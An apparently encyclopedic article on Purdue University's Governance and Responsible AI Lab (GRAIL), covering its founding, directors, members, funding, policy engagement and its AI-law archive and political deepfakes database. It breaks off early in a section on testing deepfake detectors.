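# GRAIL, Purdue University's Governance and Responsible AI Lab: its founding, directors and research mission

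## How the lab began, who directs it and what it set out to do

The Governance and Responsible AI Lab, or GRAIL, is a research group in the Department of Political Science at Purdue University in West Lafayette, Indiana. Two political scientists, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, started it in 2022 and direct it together. Its members study how governments, companies and other bodies try to steer artificial intelligence, and how the technology affects politics and people's lives. The lab has no connection with the cancer-testing company of the same name.

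AI governance is the collective effort to understand, regulate or manage AI, including through companies' internal rules and engineering societies' standards as well as laws. An AI incident is a recorded event in which the use of an AI system caused harm or nearly did. A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI to look or sound real. A deepfake of a politician that circulates in public can count as an AI incident, and the lab collects such cases.

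### The founding

In July 2022, Georgia Tech's *Public Policy Ph.D. Graduates Land Postdoc, Faculty Positions* reported that Daniel Schiff, who had just finished his doctorate there, would join Purdue's political science faculty and help launch a "Governance and Responsible AI Laboratory".

Purdue's College of Liberal Arts, which includes the department, was running 40 faculty searches for posts starting in fall 2022, according to the Jack Miller Center's job notice *Apply Now*. The college wanted the new posts to connect with technology, data science and engineering. The department was making seven hires that year, and Purdue University's *Welcoming Eleven New Faculty!* lists both directors in a first group of seven. The lab seems to be at least partly a product of this hiring plan.

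The founders started GRAIL to fill a gap they saw among university centers on AI. In Purdue University's *GRAIL researchers explore social, political implications of AI as legislation expands*, Daniel Schiff says that most of these centers concentrate on "security, international relations or technical features of AI". He and his co-director wanted to study the social, ethical and political side more broadly.

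That profile's "last updated" date of February 6, 2023 cannot be right and is probably a year too early. The profile opens with lab members discussing President Biden's executive order on AI from "last October", which he signed in October 2023. It also mentions the lab's membership of an AI safety consortium that the US standards agency NIST convened in February 2024. The date matters mainly because the profile's figures, more than 40 people and about 15 projects besides the lab's archive of AI laws, describe the lab well into its second year rather than a few months after it began.

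An outsider can't easily verify the gap the founders described, because neither the profile nor the lab's website lists the centers they had in mind. The division was also not a clean one, since Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose name puts it on the security side, became the lab's partner on that archive. But Daniel Schiff had found a similar imbalance in government. His dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff, 2022), concluded that US policy discussion gave a good deal of attention to AI's social and ethical effects, yet treated them partly superficially and subsumed them under worries about economic innovation and geopolitical competition. This finding doesn't show what academics were neglecting, but it helps explain why he thought the subject needed a lab.

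### Daniel Schiff

Schiff came to AI through philosophy. He graduated from Princeton in 2012 with a thesis called *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, and his *Curriculum Vitae* also lists a student paper on whether machine cognition requires sensory perception. His record then includes no work on AI for several years. He earned a master's degree in social policy from the University of Pennsylvania in 2013 and joined the Philadelphia Education Fund, a nonprofit in school education, as an analyst and later became its director of research, evaluation and planning. His one journal article from that time is about networks of teachers in Philadelphia.

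He returned to AI at Georgia Tech, and during his doctorate he served as secretary of the working group that developed IEEE 7010. This standard, published by a professional society of engineers, sets out how an organisation can measure an AI system's effects on human well-being. The IEEE approved it in March 2020, published it that May and still lists it as active (IEEE, 2020).

Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), in *IEEE 7010*, describe a procedure they call a well-being impact assessment, which has five activities. The organisation first asks what its system is for, who will use it (including unintended users), who else it might affect, and which good and bad effects are likely. It then puts similar questions to users and other affected people, for instance in interviews or focus groups. A company that makes AI products for schools should expect to talk to students, teachers, parents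 and administrators.

The answers inform a dashboard of indicators, which the organisation picks from established measures of well-being in domains such as health, work, education, community and the environment. For each indicator it records the source, the reason for choosing it, the domain and any changes it has made. It sometimes has to change an indicator because many existing ones measure the well-being of whole nations, and a product may affect far fewer people. The organisation then plans and carries out its data collection, taking a baseline and then repeated measurements to see whether the indicators change. Comparison with a baseline does not by itself separate the product's effect from the effects of other changes in people's lives.

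The IEEE classes IEEE 7010 as a "recommended practice", which is stronger than a guide but weaker than a full standard with requirements that adopters must meet. Schiff and colleagues attribute this to the field still learning how to measure AI's effects on well-being. They illustrate its use with hypothetical cases of self-driving cars and healthcare robots. A later group, the IEEE Standards Association's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative*, builds on IEEE 7010.

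In 2020, the people who helped write the standard called it one of the first international standards on AI's social and ethical implications and, to their knowledge, the first industry standard on AI and well-being. The *Daniel S. Schiff* page on GRAIL's website now calls it "the first AI ethics standard". The earlier, narrower wording is the better one to use.

Schiff's dissertation, completed in 2022, examined how AI got onto the US policy agenda. Political scientists call this stage agenda-setting, when people compete over which problems deserve attention and what form the solutions should take. Schiff drew on federal policy documents, statements by policymakers, journalists and members of the public in traditional and social media, and a field experiment on state legislators. Besides the imbalance already described, he found that the public seemed to have little part in directing attention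 to AI's social and ethical effects or in shaping concrete policies. Experts were driving the agenda, despite calls for public participation. Much of the lab's later interest in what citizens think about AI stems from this problem.

He then spent 2022–23 at JPMorgan Chase as the bank's founding Responsible AI Lead. *Deploying responsible AI*, which describes the bank's general approach rather than his own work, gives some idea of what "responsible AI" meant there: complying with existing and coming regulation, protecting data, limiting harm, and weighing factors such as privacy, robustness and explainability against resources and business impact. The job gave the lab a director who had seen AI governance from inside a large regulated company, after years of studying it in documents.

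### Kaylyn Jackson Schiff

Kaylyn Schiff graduated from Princeton in 2013 with a degree in public policy. She then taught for two years at Success Academy, a network of charter schools in New York City, and earned a master's in childhood education from Fordham University. From 2015 to 2017, according to her curriculum vitae, she was assistant director of data and assessment at an education organisation in West Philadelphia.

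She completed her doctorate at Emory University in 2022 with a dissertation titled *The Digital Citizen: The Impact of Technology on Public Participation and Government Responsiveness*. It won the American Political Science Association's 2023 Leonard D. White Award for the best dissertation in public administration. One related paper uses requests filed through SeeClickFix, an online tool for reporting local problems, to study whether collective input from residents affects the services they get. Another uses San Francisco's 311 service, which handles non-emergency requests to the city.

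She also brought a specialism in policing to the lab. She has belonged to Emory's Politics of Policing Lab since 2018, and before GRAIL existed she co-wrote articles on police shootings and on federal grants of military equipment to local police. According to GRAIL's page *Kaylyn J. Schiff*, she focuses on quantitative and experimental methods, which she uses to study how officials respond to what citizens tell them.

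Daniel Schiff's earlier research on how an issue reaches officials complemented Kaylyn Schiff's on how officials treat the people who contact them. Before the lab gave their collaboration a name, a base at Purdue and students, they had presented joint work on false claims of misinformation in 2020 and published an article with Patrick Pierson on government use of AI in 2021.

### A first year spent elsewhere

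During the lab's first academic year, Daniel Schiff was on industry leave at the bank and Kaylyn Schiff held a postdoctoral post at Yale University's Institution for Social and Policy Studies. Both directors date their Purdue appointments from 2022, but Georgia Tech gave fall 2023 as his starting date, and the first Purdue course she lists is also from fall 2023.

Daniel Schiff organised and moderated a session at an IEEE ethics conference at Purdue in 2023, and he and Lucas Wiese, a Purdue doctoral student, had a poster there that May. 2022 is best understood as the year of the appointments and the name. The papers that introduced the lab's two main databases, on AI laws and on political deepfakes, both came out in 2024.

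Sources also disagree about the directors' rank because some use an outdated title. Purdue's trustees promoted both directors to associate professor on April 10, 2026, effective August 17, according to Purdue University's *Faculty promotions and tenure approved by trustees* (2026). Purdue University's *Political Science Directory* now lists both as associate professors, but older biographies still use "assistant professor". Purdue University's *Daniel Schiff* has the new title in its heading and the old one in its text.

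### The mission

GRAIL says its mission is to support research on "the social, ethical, and governance implications of artificial intelligence" and of other emerging or influential technologies. It aims to produce rigorous work that is useful to policymakers, with students in leading roles. Kaylyn Schiff gave Purdue University a more concrete and more testable description, saying that the lab gathers information about AI and the policies that govern it, archives those policy decisions and tries to "see what consequences come from them".

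The lab broadly defines the two main words in its official mission. Governance includes the work of legislators and regulators, as well as that of companies, industry bodies, professional organisations, media watchdogs, civil society groups and individuals. On this definition, Daniel Schiff was already doing governance when he helped write a voluntary engineering standard, and again when he worked on responsible AI for a bank, though neither job involved making law.

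GRAIL uses "responsibility" to mean the social, ethical, policy and legal implications of a technology for individuals, communities, society or the natural world. Most people would take the word to mean that somebody has to answer for an outcome. The lab's idea of responsibility overlaps with governance, since a change in policy can be both an effect of AI and an attempt to govern it. Together the two definitions cover almost everything about AI, and the lab says it is also interested in other technologies, including established ones, so the definitions do little to narrow its remit.

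The lab claims special expertise in the social and domestic side of AI policy and gives four examples: education, criminal justice, misinformation and the future of work. Each can be traced to the directors' work before 2022. Both had worked in education, and Daniel Schiff had published on AI in schools in 2020. Criminal justice was Kaylyn Schiff's second field. Their joint work on misinformation was under way by 2020, and in 2021 Daniel Schiff and Luisa Nazareno, later a faculty affiliate of the lab, published an article on automation and workers' well-being. This was a sensible way to start a small lab, but it means the list reflects what the founders knew how to study more than where AI matters most.

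### "Amongst the earliest scholars"

GRAIL's claim that its researchers are "amongst the earliest scholars in the fields of AI policy and AI ...", with work going back to the 2000s, deserves checking. Daniel Schiff similarly dates his own focus on AI ethics and governance to the late 2000s on his personal website.

The dated record of Schiff's work on AI does not go back to the late 2000s. He was probably in his first years as an undergraduate then, since his thesis on AI ethics is from 2012 and a student who graduated that year would normally have arrived in 2008. An older version of his *Curriculum Vitae* lists one publication from the 2000s, a 2007 article in the journal *Nanotechnology* about the light that thin silicon nitride films give off. His first published papers on AI date from 2019. In one of them, he and Jason Borenstein consider how doctors should talk to patients about AI's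 role in their care.

Kaylyn Schiff finished her first degree in 2013, and her AI publications begin in the 2020s. All the faculty on *People*, an older GRAIL membership list, are assistant professors. Academics in the United States usually hold that rank in the first several years after a doctorate, so the lab's other faculty are also unlikely to have a body of work from the 2000s.

Schiff's 2012 undergraduate thesis on AI ethics was early by most people's standards, though established scholars were already discussing the subject. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) had drafted a handbook chapter with the same title as the thesis, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. In July 2012, a congress in Birmingham, England, had enough contributors on AI and moral responsibility to fill a volume, which Gunkel, Bryson and Torrance (2012) edited as *The Machine Question*.

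The claim is much stronger for AI policy. As late as 2023, Schiff's *Looking through a policy window* described the whole area as "nascent", with dozens of countries drafting strategies and relatively few adopting formal regulation. By then Schiff had written a dissertation on AI policy and co-written a review of AI ethics documents from governments, companies and nonprofits around the world. GRAIL also makes a more modest claim, to have fostered some of the first rigorous research on AI in political science, public policy and public administration. That claim fits the dates better, although the directors' 2021 article on government use of AI, in the journal *Public Administration*, came out before the lab existed.

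## The lab's place at Purdue, its members, partners and funders

GRAIL is a group in Purdue's Department of Political Science. It describes itself as a non-profit research center but adds that it is at heart a lab. The second description is closer to how it works, since colleagues and students join the two directors on particular projects. Swati Srivastava founded another group in the department on technology and politics, the International Politics and Responsible Tech lab, which reflects her work on the power of large technology companies.

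GRAIL has two affiliations beyond the department. One is with CL@I, the College of Liberal Arts' AI initiative, which lists the college's AI researchers by department. The five listed under Political Science are the two GRAIL directors, their colleague Tyler Girard, Srivastava and Bryce Dietrich. The list also includes philosophers, such as Corey Maley, who works on the nature of computation. Affiliation with CL@I seems to mean little more than a place in this network.

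The other is with the university-wide Institute for Physical AI (IPAI). "Physical AI" is Purdue's term for AI that works with the physical world, in fields from farm technology to health care. Purdue for Life's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* describes a plan to add 50 faculty members in AI research over five years. Computer scientist Ananth Grama directs the institute. He took over from an interim director who had served since 2023, according to New India Abroad's *Purdue names Ananth Grama director of Physical AI institute*.

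Daniel Schiff sits on the steering committee of the Institute for Physical Artificial Intelligence (IPAI). He is the only political scientist among the 20 members listed in the institute's *Directory*, most of whom are engineers, computer scientists or natural scientists. The seat gives GRAIL a say in a much larger and more technical organisation, though his curriculum vitae doesn't list IPAI or CL@I as the funder of any grant. Since 2025 he has also served on Purdue's Institutional Data and AI Ethics Review Board.

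### Who belongs to the lab

GRAIL defines membership loosely. According to its *Student Opportunities*, undergraduates can affiliate through a research project, a course, a fellowship or an approved independent study. Graduate students join by co-writing papers or working as research assistants, and the lab sometimes has temporary funding for them. Professors join by mentoring students, collaborating on research or helping with lab activities.

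Besides the directors, the lab has two core faculty members, both at Purdue. Girard studies global financial governance and technological change, with a side interest in measurement methods. He co-wrote the paper that introduced AGORA, the lab's archive of AI laws, and is studying with the directors whether ethics audits lead people to trust AI. J.P. Messina is a philosopher who writes about free speech, political authority and Kant. He is now an associate professor and has written a book, *Private Censorship*, according to GRAIL's *Core Faculty*. Messina appears on none of the peer-reviewed papers that Daniel Schiff lists, so "core" may reflect his standing in the lab more than joint research.

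The outside affiliates have arguably shaped the lab's output more. GRAIL lists four:

- Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina who studies the practical concerns of police, including technology and personnel.
- Josh McCrain, a political scientist at the University of Utah whose interests include lobbying, Congress and policing.
- Luisa Nazareno of Virginia Commonwealth University, who studies what new technologies do to workers, including people in gig work.
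- Stephanie Kelley, a management scientist at Saint Mary's University in Halifax, Canada, who specialises in AI ethics in financial services and has contributed to AI ethics policies at the Monetary Authority of Singapore and Canada's financial regulator.

Adams and McCrain regularly write about policing with both directors. Kelley and Daniel Schiff published a 2025 article on the new business of auditing AI systems for ethical problems. Members' titles are not entirely consistent, since GRAIL's *Faculty Affiliate* also describes Adams as "senior faculty" of the lab.

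Most doctoral affiliates work on one main project. GRAIL's *Graduate Affiliate* lists Ogadinma Enwereazu, who studies international security, as the graduate lead for AGORA. Indira Patil works on AI SHARE, a collection of survey questions and results on public attitudes to AI, and Narek Abelian works on the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database. Lucas Wiese, whose background is in computing, works on AI and jobs. Chandler Robinson, who is based at the University of Utah, works on policing.

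Undergraduates do much of the lab's data coding, which means reading a law or a survey, or watching a deepfake, and recording its features in set categories. GRAIL's *Undergraduate Affiliate* describes a political science student who collects and codes deepfakes, and a student of AI and political science codes surveys for the lab. The quality of the lab's databases therefore depends heavily on how well it trains students and checks their work.

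GRAIL's own profiles are not a reliable record of its current members. They still list Christina Walker as a doctoral candidate, although she has left for a faculty post. Dated bylines in *AI Policy Corner*, a column that lab members write for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a Canadian nonprofit, are more reliable. In September and October 2026, the column identified Enwereazu and Ahmet Ergurum, a doctoral candidate at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, as GRAIL graduate affiliates, and Delainie Nichols and Tasneem Ahmed as undergraduate research assistants.

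### How large it is

In February 2024 the lab had over 40 faculty members, students and affiliates from six universities, according to Purdue University's *GRAIL joins new Department of Commerce consortium dedicated to AI safety*. The 2026 figures look much larger. Schiff's *About* lists 31 contributors to the deepfakes database, 26 to AGORA, 23 to AI SHARE, 8 to a project on policing technology and 29 to FAIRWORK, which studies forecasts of AI's effects on jobs. These lists total 117 entries, and Schiff counts about 30 more students under independent studies, courses and fellowships.

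The lab seems to have grown moderately since 2024, but the rosters don't show that it has tripled in size. Two students appear on two of the five rosters, and many of the 30 or so extra students are already on a roster. More importantly, the rosters seem to include everyone who has ever contributed. FAIRWORK had "more than a dozen" students when it won its main grant, according to Purdue University's *Purdue Faculty Receives NSF Grant to Study How AI Labor Forecasts Influence*. That is about half of its present roster. If the other projects have a similar ratio, perhaps 50 or 60 students are active at a time, though this is a rough guess.

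The lab's reach across universities is also hard to measure. GRAIL's *Industry and Civil Society Engagement* lists 15 universities, including Purdue itself, Cornell, Edinburgh and the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil. The list doesn't distinguish a long research partnership from a single shared student, and it omits the National University of Singapore, though four of FAIRWORK's contributors are from there.

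Several former members have found academic jobs at other universities. Walker is an assistant professor at the University of Georgia, and Alex Wilhelm, another Purdue doctoral student from the lab, is an assistant professor at Kennesaw State University. Chee Hae Chung, a postdoctoral researcher at Purdue, moved to the Belfer Center at Harvard's Kennedy School. Hanna Sistek went to Harvard's center for ethics, and Bhargavi Ganesh, an affiliate with a doctorate from Edinburgh, joined an AI accountability lab at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Yu Lu, who worked on AI SHARE as an undergraduate, earned a master's degree at Pennsylvania and returned to Purdue for a doctorate.

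All eight people Schiff names as recent successes went on to academic posts or further degrees. None went into government or an AI company, which is a little surprising for a lab that wants to be useful to policymakers. But only one of the eight started as an undergraduate, and undergraduates are the members most likely to leave academia.

### The money

Most of the lab's outside money is for research on the police. These are the three largest outside grants on which Daniel Schiff is an investigator, along with the small awards from Google and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from advanced technology:

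| Funder | Amount | Years | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institute of Justice | $972,000 | 2024–25 | Evaluating police reforms |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | $210,000 | 2025–28 | How forecasts about AI and jobs affect beliefs and policy preferences |
| Arnold Ventures | $184,374 | 2024–26 | Administrative data from police departments |
| Google Research | $5,000 | 2023 | AI literacy of undergraduates in the US, Germany and the UK |
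| Future of Life Institute | $5,000 | 2025 | The political deepfakes database |

The five grants total about $1.38 million, of which $220,000, or 16%, is for work on AI. But only a quarter of the National Institute of Justice grant came to Purdue, as GRAIL acknowledges. Counting only that quarter, about $243,000, cuts the total to roughly $647,000 and raises the AI share to about a third. The lab itself received less than this, since researchers at other universities share the NSF and Arnold Ventures grants.

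The two policing grants fit the directors' interests better than the lab's name, since neither is an AI grant. The larger one funds a study of police reform that uses big data and causal inference, meaning statistical methods for telling whether a reform caused a change. Criminal justice is one of the four areas in which GRAIL claims expertise, and some of its policing work does concern AI and surveillance.

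The NSF grant, which averages $70,000 a year across two universities, is the lab's one large outside award for AI research. Daniel Schiff and Nazareno plan a survey experiment with policymakers, business managers and workers. They will show participants scholarly forecasts that vary in tone, the amount of disruption and the groups of workers concerned. They will then measure changes in participants' beliefs, their support for policies such as retraining programs, and how they would want workplaces to adopt AI. Purdue also promises a public website where people can compare forecasts by occupation, industry, demographic group and method.

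Purdue has given slightly more money to the lab's AI work than outside funders have. Daniel Schiff lists five internal awards totaling $270,000. The largest is $175,000 for Chung's postdoctoral fellowship, and the others include $25,000 for AI SHARE and $20,000 for research on the harms of deepfakes. Outside awards for AI total $235,000, including $5,000 from the Rapoport Family Foundation and $10,000 from Nazareno's school. That total excludes a $400,000 NSF grant for teaching computing ethics, which began in 2021, before the lab existed, and on which Schiff was a faculty associate rather than an investigator.

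With internal money included, AI probably accounts for about half of the funding that has reached Purdue. This estimate is based on one director's grants, and other members may hold more. Either way, GRAIL is small by the standards of funded research centers, and it can sustain so many projects partly because students contribute through courses, fellowships and independent study. GRAIL also mentions grant proposals "totalling 10M+", but these are requests rather than money received, and the awards above total far less.

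### Policy work

GRAIL's best-known policy connection is with NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC), which was set up to support the government's new AI Safety Institute. GRAIL was one of more than 200 founding members, alongside the largest AI companies, universities and civil society groups. In *Our Policy Engagement*, the lab reports having members on all of the consortium's working groups. That is a lot for a small lab, but GRAIL doesn't cite any guideline or standard that its members changed.

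In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the title. GRAIL now lists the center as a partner under the new name. On its policy page, the lab still claims membership of AISIC under the old name, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute still lists AISIC as a partner. These listings show that organisations still value the association, but they are not good evidence that the working groups still meet or that GRAIL is active in them.

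GRAIL works with the Academic Alliance for AI Policy, a network of scholars whose steering committee includes Daniel Schiff. He spoke on a 2024 alliance panel about misinformation and deepfakes, and at a 2025 forum about regulating AI companions for children and teenagers, which the alliance held with the advocacy group Public Citizen. GRAIL says its work with the alliance comes with "strong federal policymaker and media relationships", but outsiders can't easily verify this.

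GRAIL also reports advising on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act. It led a workshop with Future Caucus, an organisation for younger lawmakers, to brief Indiana legislators on AI governance and legislative trends. Both activities gave the lab access to people writing rules, but it doesn't identify any clause in the code or bill in Indiana that changed because of its advice, which it would need to do to show influence.

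GRAIL co-leads the Survey of AI in Local Government (SAIL-GOV), a research project the lab counts as policy work because it concerns local AI governance. Local officials may find the results useful, but surveying governments is different from influencing them.

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine cited one of the co-directors in a rapid expert consultation on how state and local governments can bring AI into their decisions. This is the clearest sign that a policy body has used the lab's research. Schiff says his own work fed into policymaking at the US Commerce Department, the European Parliament, the OECD and Australia's science agency. His CV lists the same four bodies under "Policy Coverage", which suggests that they cited or discussed his work but doesn't show that any of them decided differently as a result.

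Students do the lab's most regular public writing. In AI Policy Corner, the column for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, members of the AGORA team explain particular laws and policy developments. After a break that began in late May, pieces appeared every two weeks from September 1 to October 13, 2026. They covered a US executive order on advanced AI, the United Nations and military AI, a Texas bill on AI training for government employees, and the role of private firms in AI security. Schiff says the column reaches more than 17,000 subscribers, though they may not all be readers or policymakers. The column gives students practice in explaining policy to a general audience and makes public use of the archive.

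### Contact with technical AI safety

Little of this work touches technical AI safety, which tries to make AI systems reliable and controllable. The lab's closest contact with that field is *Open problems in frontier AI risk management*, a 2026 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford. The report is about managing the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Its authors include technical researchers such as Stephen Casper and governance specialists such as Robert Trager.

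Daniel Schiff lists the report among his publications. He also co-organised and spoke at a 2026 workshop of the same name, which involved the Oxford initiative and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. His part in the writing was probably modest, since his curriculum vitae shortens the report's long author list to 20 names and his own is not among them. His earlier published work on extreme AI risk was a 2024 handbook chapter, written with S. Campos, on the philanthropists who fund efforts to reduce such risks.

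## Collections of AI laws and political deepfakes

GRAIL's two main databases turn AI laws and political deepfakes into data that researchers can sort, count and compare.

### How AGORA is made

AGORA (the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive) collects AI laws, regulations, standards and similar documents. GRAIL's partner on the archive, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), publishes it through the Emerging Technology Observatory. In *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, Arnold, Schiff and colleagues give two main reasons for building it: existing trackers rarely explained how they chose their documents, and people who study AI rules had no shared vocabulary for describing what the rules contain.

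A document qualifies if it "directly and substantively" addresses the development, deployment or use of AI. "Directly" rules out most older, general laws, even those that apply to AI. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 doesn't qualify, but federal guidance on applying it to racially discriminatory AI would. "Substantively" rules out documents that mention AI only in passing or in background text, such as the congressional findings in a bill. The words "artificial intelligence" don't have to appear, so a law on self-driving cars or synthetic media can qualify.

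Screeners find candidate documents in official sources such as Congress.gov, other groups' trackers and researchers' informal lists. One person decides whether a document belongs and can ask colleagues about hard cases. Screeners also split up very large laws. For example, the annual US defense authorization act is mostly unrelated to AI, so AGORA stores its AI provisions as separate documents. This makes the provisions easier to find, but it means the number of documents in AGORA differs from the number of laws.

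An annotator then reads the document in full and decides which of 77 codes apply. A second person, the validator, also reads it in full and discusses any disagreements with the annotator. Both look only at text with practical effect and count only what it states or clearly implies.

The codes fall into five groups. Arnold and colleagues illustrate the bias code with a rule that bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit in the past year. The table below applies the codes to that rule. Apart from the bias code, the entries are interpretations of how the codes would probably apply, and AGORA's own record for the law may differ.

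| Group | What coders look for | The hiring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | Features of an AI system that make harm more likely, such as bias or poor security | Bias applies |
| Harms | Consequences the document means to prevent, such as injury or financial loss | A judgment call, since the rule names no harm but losing a job offer is an obvious one |
| Governance strategies | What the document does about AI, such as requiring disclosure | Evaluation applies, since an audit is a kind of evaluation |
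| Incentives | Rewards or penalties that encourage compliance, such as subsidies or fines | The quoted passage sets no penalty, but a fine elsewhere in the law would count |
| Application domains | Sectors the document specifically addresses, such as health care or defense | The coder has to decide which broad sector, if any, covers hiring |

At first, coders mostly applied the codes to whole documents. One document had 43 codes, and a user could not easily tell which passage each code referred to. Coders now usually code each segment separately, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*. In the hiring example, they would apply the bias code to the section on audits and a code for fines to the section on penalties.

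A commercial language model now drafts the summaries, and people still assign the codes. New records go online once a screener has approved them, before anyone has coded them or checked the summary. The dataset flags these records, and anyone doing statistics with AGORA should filter them out first.

### How far the coders agree

To test the coding, Arnold and colleagues gave 21 documents to two separate annotator-validator pairs. Each pair made 1,617 yes-or-no decisions, one for every code on every document. Agreement on a measure called Gwet's AC1 was 0.83 overall, and ranged from 0.43 to 1 across the codes. The formula is:

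AC1 = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The median document has 8 of the 77 codes, so two pairs will often agree by chance because both leave a code off.

AC1 can be fairly high because of these shared absences. Suppose each pair applies a rare code to two of the 21 documents, but they have only one of those documents in common. The pairs agree on 19 of 21 documents and AC1 is 0.88, though they agree on only one of the three documents to which either pair applied the code. Cohen's kappa, a more common measure, would be 0.45. AC1 is a defensible choice for rare codes, because kappa can be very low even when coders hardly ever disagree. But a high AC1 can mostly reflect agreement about what documents don't cover.

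The published figures also seem to be mislabeled. Arnold and colleagues report a second measure, Guilford's G, as 91.4 with a low of 71.4. For yes-or-no codes, AC1 can never be lower than G, but their reported AC1 of 0.83 is. The numbers are consistent if 91.4 is the percentage of agreement and 0.83 is G. The low of 71.4 would then mean that the pairs agreed on 15 of the 21 documents for the weakest code. The true AC1 would be somewhat higher than 0.83, so the error, if it is one, makes the coding look worse than it was.

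Researchers who use AGORA should therefore check the score for the code they need. The test didn't cover screening, in which one person decides whether a document is included. Arnold and colleagues hoped to have two people screen each document if they had the capacity.

### From 168 documents to more than 1,000

AGORA launched in a test version in July 2024 with 168 fully coded documents and another 278 in progress. Of the 168, 140 were US federal laws or regulations, or sections of them. The official release followed on December 11, 2024, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. By then the collection also had hundreds of documents from states, cities, federal agencies, international bodies and other countries, especially China, as the observatory's *Know more about AI policy* describes. CSET (2026) reported that by April 2026 researchers at MIT had mapped more than 1,000 AGORA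 documents to their own categories of AI risk.

AGORA is a joint product of GRAIL and Georgetown's CSET. CSET hosts the website and the data. Zachary Arnold of CSET designed the codebook with GRAIL's two directors, and students at both universities have done the coding. Of the 11 people who wrote the paper introducing AGORA, seven were at Georgetown and four were at Purdue.

CSET later announced that MIT's AI Risk Initiative and Carnegie Mellon's EncyclopAIdia team would join GRAIL in finding, screening and coding documents, while CSET continued to host AGORA. The announcement is undated but probably came out in the second half of July or early August 2026. It was not on the Emerging Technology Observatory's list of posts on July 16, and it calls Daniel Schiff an assistant professor, a rank he held until mid-August.

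The new teams could help most with coverage. AGORA aims to include every US federal law and regulation on AI proposed or enacted since 2020, adding each within a few months of its appearance. The documentation describes collection for US states and other countries as ad hoc and "not necessarily comprehensive or representative". The project has been focusing more on the states, and the Emerging Technology Observatory published the third post in a series on state AI governance on October 29, 2026.

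### What AGORA can answer

AGORA is best for questions about which rules exist and what they cover. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring California's 2024 AI Bills in AGORA* uses it to analyze eight of the 18 AI laws California enacted that year. Transparency was the most common risk factor, followed by safety and privacy, and disclosure was the most common governance strategy, followed by evaluation. AGORA had not coded the other ten laws, so these rankings might change once they are included. A lawmaker elsewhere could use the same codes to find examples for drafting a disclosure rule.

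The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate which risks AGORA's documents cover. Security vulnerabilities, failures of governance and unreliable systems were among the most commonly covered. AI welfare, risks from several AI systems interacting, and the concentration of power were among the least. The results are useful evidence of what US lawmakers have and haven't written about, but much weaker evidence about the world's governments, because the collection leans heavily towards the United States and documents in English. A simple count also gives a failed bill the same weight as a law in force, though users can separate the two.

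AGORA can't show whether a law works. It can record that a city requires bias audits of hiring software, but not whether employers ran the audits or whether hiring became fairer. It therefore serves the first aim Kaylyn Schiff described, archiving policy decisions. To trace the consequences of those decisions, researchers would have to combine it with other evidence, such as enforcement records or hiring data. They would use AGORA mainly to find which laws to study and when they took effect.

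### The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database

The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database (PDID) is more fully GRAIL's own project. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2023) presented it as a response to a weakness in earlier studies, many of which tested people's reactions to fakes the researchers had made themselves. The lab wanted a record of fakes that had reached the public. It began collecting them in June 2023 and circulated the paper later that year, before its formal publication in 2024.

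Coders first used a snowball search, starting with news reports about a prominent deepfake and following links to other articles and social media posts to find more cases. They included images and videos about political figures, issues or events, but left out audio-only recordings. They also included cheapfakes, which are misleading media made with simple editing such as cropping or splicing. The database has some authentic images too, because people sometimes call real footage fake, and politicians can benefit from doing so.

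For each case, coders record who made and shared the item, whom it targets and how many people viewed or liked it. They note whether the person sharing it presented it as real, whether a fact-checker has examined it, and visible signs of fakery such as extra fingers. Other fields need more interpretation. Coders judge the aim, such as satire or damage to someone's reputation, and identify the hero, villain, plot and moral of the story in the fake.

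The categories of harm are deliberately broader than those in other collections of AI incidents. One widely used definition, which CSET developed and the AI Incident Database applies, requires an identifiable entity that was harmed and a direct link between the harm and an AI system's behavior. This definition works when a self-driving car hits someone but fits political misinformation poorly, because people see many messages over months, some of them contradictory, and it is hard to trace a loss of trust in elections to one video.

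Walker and colleagues therefore added less tangible social and political harms. They use separate fields for the harm a fake depicts, which may be violence, discrimination, a human rights violation or environmental damage, and for whether news reports give evidence of real-world harm. For example, a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon depicted violence, but the harm that followed was financial, a brief dip in the US stock market. Merging the two fields would make depicted violence look as if it had really happened.

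By October 2025 the PDID had 939 images and 502 videos. By then the lab's analysts had begun checking five social media platforms every week, using separate Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning accounts, and taking cases from fact-checkers and other databases. Two people coded each case, and a third settled persistent disagreements.

The weekly checks should catch some fakes that never make the news, but the PDID still can't show how common political deepfakes are. Nobody knows how many the coders missed, and the ones they found are mostly American, in English and prominent. A change in the search method can also look like a change in the deepfakes themselves. Walker and colleagues were too optimistic in hoping that the database would help reveal the prevalence of political deepfakes. The database is much better for studying what well-known fakes look like, whom they target and how people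 use them.

### Testing deepfake detectors

The collection is also a good test for software meant to detect deepfakes. Developers usually train and test detectors on fakes made in a laboratory, which tend to show clear faces in clean footage. Political fakes on social media may show a crowd or a burning flag, and platforms have usually compressed them. A Purdue computing group led by Shu Hu worked with Walker and Daniel Schiff to test detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from the PDID (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Fit for Purpose?*).

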